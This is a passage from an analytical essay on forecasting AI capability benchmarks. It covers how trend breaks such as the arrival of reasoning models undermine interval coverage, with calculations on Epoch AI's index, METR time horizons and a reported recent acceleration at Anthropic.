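These questions were not about AI benchmarks, and some required little forecasting. One asked how many deaths officials would have confirmed by October 2025 in an Air India crash that had happened in June. Easy questions like that should raise coverage, so the shortfall is more worrying. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so current models may be better calibrated. Even so, the results don't justify assuming that a language model's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time without checking its record.

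### Jumps and changes of slope

All these methods rely on the recent past, so a trend break can make them fail. How quickly they fail depends on whether the break is a jump or a change of slope.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic calculates its own version. Suppose such an index has been rising by 15.5 points a year, about the earlier pace of Anthropic's version. If the pace doubles just after someone makes a forecast, the forecast will be about 4 points too low after three months and 15.5 points too low after a year. If the index instead jumps by 8 points at that time and then resumes its old pace, the forecast will be 8 points too low from then on, which is a larger error than the doubled pace causes in the first six months.

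The error from a trend break also depends on when the break happens. If the pace of progress doubles halfway through the forecast year, the error at the end is about 8 points, compared with 15.5 if it doubles at the start. A sudden jump in the score causes its full error even on the last day of the year, as the Minerva result did on MATH.

After a jump, a forecaster can start from the new level and use the old pace. After a change of slope, forecasts made this way will keep falling short until the forecaster recognises the new pace. It may take several results to tell the two kinds of break apart. The people who forecast too high a FrontierMath score after o3 may have mistaken a jump for a lasting change of pace.

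"Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have caused both kinds of break. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The table shows how a forecast would have fared if it had started from the June 2024 record of 130.0 and added 6 points a year.

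| Date | Best model | Actual score | Forecast | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 133.0 | +9.7 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 135.8 | +11.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 141.8 | +20.7 |

Most of the first year's error had appeared by December 2024, and the faster pace accounted for much of the later error. The comparison favors the forecaster because the figure of 6 points a year includes models released after June 2024. From GPT-4 to the June 2024 record, the index rose only about 3 points a year.

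### What rare breaks do to coverage

Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes when there is no break but only 10% when there is one, and that the chance of a break is 20% a year. The chance of avoiding a break for *t* years is 0.8^*t*, so

coverage = 0.8 × 0.8^*t* + 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^*t*)

| Forecast length | Chance of at least one break | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 76% |
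| 6 months | 11% | 73% |
| 1 year | 20% | 66% |
| 3 years | 49% | 46% |

Trend breaks barely affect the coverage of three-month intervals, and detecting the difference would take hundreds of independent intervals. Most three-year intervals miss the outcome, even though the forecaster is equally skilled at every forecast length when the trend holds.

Widening the intervals helps only up to a point. If coverage after a break stayed at 10%, the intervals would have to cover 97.5% of outcomes without a break to reach 80% coverage over one year. With normally distributed errors, they would have to be about 75% wider. Over three years, even intervals that never missed without a break would have total coverage of only 56%. To do better, the forecaster would have to extend the intervals far enough to include the scores that breaks produce.

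The problem is easy to miss in a short record. The chance of five years without a break is 0.8^5, or about 33%. After five such years, the forecaster would appear very well calibrated, with 80% coverage, even though long-run coverage for one-year forecasts is 66%. Even if the yearly chance of a break were 45%, which would reduce true coverage to under 50%, there would still be about a 5% chance of five years without one.

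AI Digest's survey may be an example. It asked about scores at the end of 2025, more than a year after reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI describes its index's progress since September 2024 as linear. The respondents' 81% coverage therefore comes mostly from a period when the new trend continued.

Adding more benchmarks helps little, because one general break causes many forecasts to miss at once. In this example, a forecaster with ten one-year intervals would get about eight right in a year without a break and about one right in a year with one. The correlation between whether any two intervals are right is about 0.35. Under the approximation given earlier for correlated outcomes, the ten intervals are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than three.

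The number of years matters much more than the number of benchmarks. Even with enough benchmarks to average out all chance variation except that between years, yearly coverage would have a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Averaging over five years would reduce this to about 12.5 points. Reducing it to 4 points, the precision that 100 independent intervals provide, would take 49 years.

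Pandemic forecasters have had many more turning points to learn from. Each week during the COVID-19 pandemic, research teams forecast the number of cases in each US state for the next one to four weeks, with intervals. Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. While cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50%.

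If the errors followed a bell curve, 80% intervals would have contained the outcome about a third of the time at best. Using a third instead of 10% in the example above raises coverage to 71% for one-year forecasts and 57% for three-year forecasts. Coverage over three years would still be well below the stated 80%.

Pandemic forecasts provide more evidence about trend breaks than AI benchmark forecasts do. Although neighbouring states often had waves at about the same time, there were several waves, and forecasters learned the results within weeks. They could measure how interval coverage differed between rising, falling and stable periods. Benchmark forecasters have perhaps one or two general breaks to study and cannot tell whether the next one will be similar.

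### How often have AI trends changed?

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it tested: its own index, METR's 50% time horizon and a combined index of mathematics benchmarks. Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

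Other curves that bend upwards also did well on each measure, so the data can't establish a precise growth rate. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as AI companies began to use more computing power when a model answers a question, and more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. Any of these three changes could have contributed to the acceleration. The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before they existed.

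METR's time horizons show a similar change. In its January 2026 update, METR estimated how long the best horizon took to double over different periods:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The choice of period can change a one-year forecast nearly fivefold. METR's updated estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. Extending that by one year at these three rates gives about 19, 37 or 93 hours. The 37-hour projection is barely inside Cotra's 60% interval from January, and the 93-hour one is far outside it.

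Part of the difference comes from METR's change of tasks, which made the trend steeper. METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days with its older collection and 131 days with the new one. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the older collection also showed faster growth since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days, so the new tasks can't explain the whole change.

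In November 2026, after examining Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, METR reported a further acceleration, with the company probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said the past year's benchmark progress equalled that of the two years before it.

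METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster than before. A forecaster who plotted capability against computing power, as Wright's law relates cost to production, would probably have missed the acceleration too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

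The acceleration surprised even people who know the field well. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The public can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of the material METR found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. METR's estimate was higher than the earlier estimate of 1.7 times in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released. A question about the best published score would not reflect these models' progress until Anthropic reported their results.

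### Is the latest acceleration real?

A few scores are often not enough to tell a real acceleration from noise, or even a jump from a change of slope. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* reports how Anthropic estimated the growth of its index, with the break in different places, after announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6.

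The second estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which appears to have scored about 161 on the company's chart. A year later, the index would reach about 177 if that score was only a one-time jump, 190 if progress continued at the new pace from the first estimate, and 228 if it continued at the pace from the second. One model's score was not enough evidence to choose among these forecasts.

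Whether progress appears to have accelerated can also depend on the index. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and other multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence near the top of Epoch AI's index.

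Epoch AI's published scores give limited support to a second break. The record score rose at about 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and at about 18 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 set a new record in June 2026. But no model listed by 2 August had beaten that score, and including those eight weeks reduces the later pace to about 15 points a year. The difference between 13 and 18 points a year comes to just over 3 points in eight months, and the 90% interval around Claude Fable 5's score extends about 3 points in each direction.

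METR's horizon estimates from the spring were also inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But Lee argued that METR's range for Opus 4.6 was too wide to tell whether progress had accelerated. METR's later findings at Anthropic strengthen the case for a real change because they draw on many internal measurements and interviews as well as a few public scores. However, METR says growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling would be a return to a more normal pace.

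Another objection is that the acceleration is real but applies mainly to tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. AI companies can use reinforcement learning most easily on such tasks. In Epoch AI's analysis, the exception to the acceleration was WeirdML, whose scores were best fitted by a single straight line. This benchmark consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and models get five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. However, only about a year of WeirdML scores came from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

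This objection matters little for benchmark forecasts, because almost all benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks. If progress accelerates only on such tasks, forecasters' intervals will still miss the actual scores.

The trend could also break downward. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after METR's January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer increase it so quickly. In its November report, METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this. If growth slowed, outcomes would fall below the intervals of forecasters who had just adopted the faster trend. Forecasters would be more likely to make this mistake if they raised the upper end of their intervals after every surprise without keeping the lower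 end low enough.

Counting past breaks gives a rough estimate of the yearly chance of another. If the arrival of reasoning models was the only general break between the start of 2023 and November 2026, the chance is close to the example's 20%. If Anthropic's recent acceleration is also a break and applies to the whole field, the chance is nearer 40%. On the example's other assumptions, 80% intervals would then have coverage of about 72% at three months, 52% at one year and 25% at three years.
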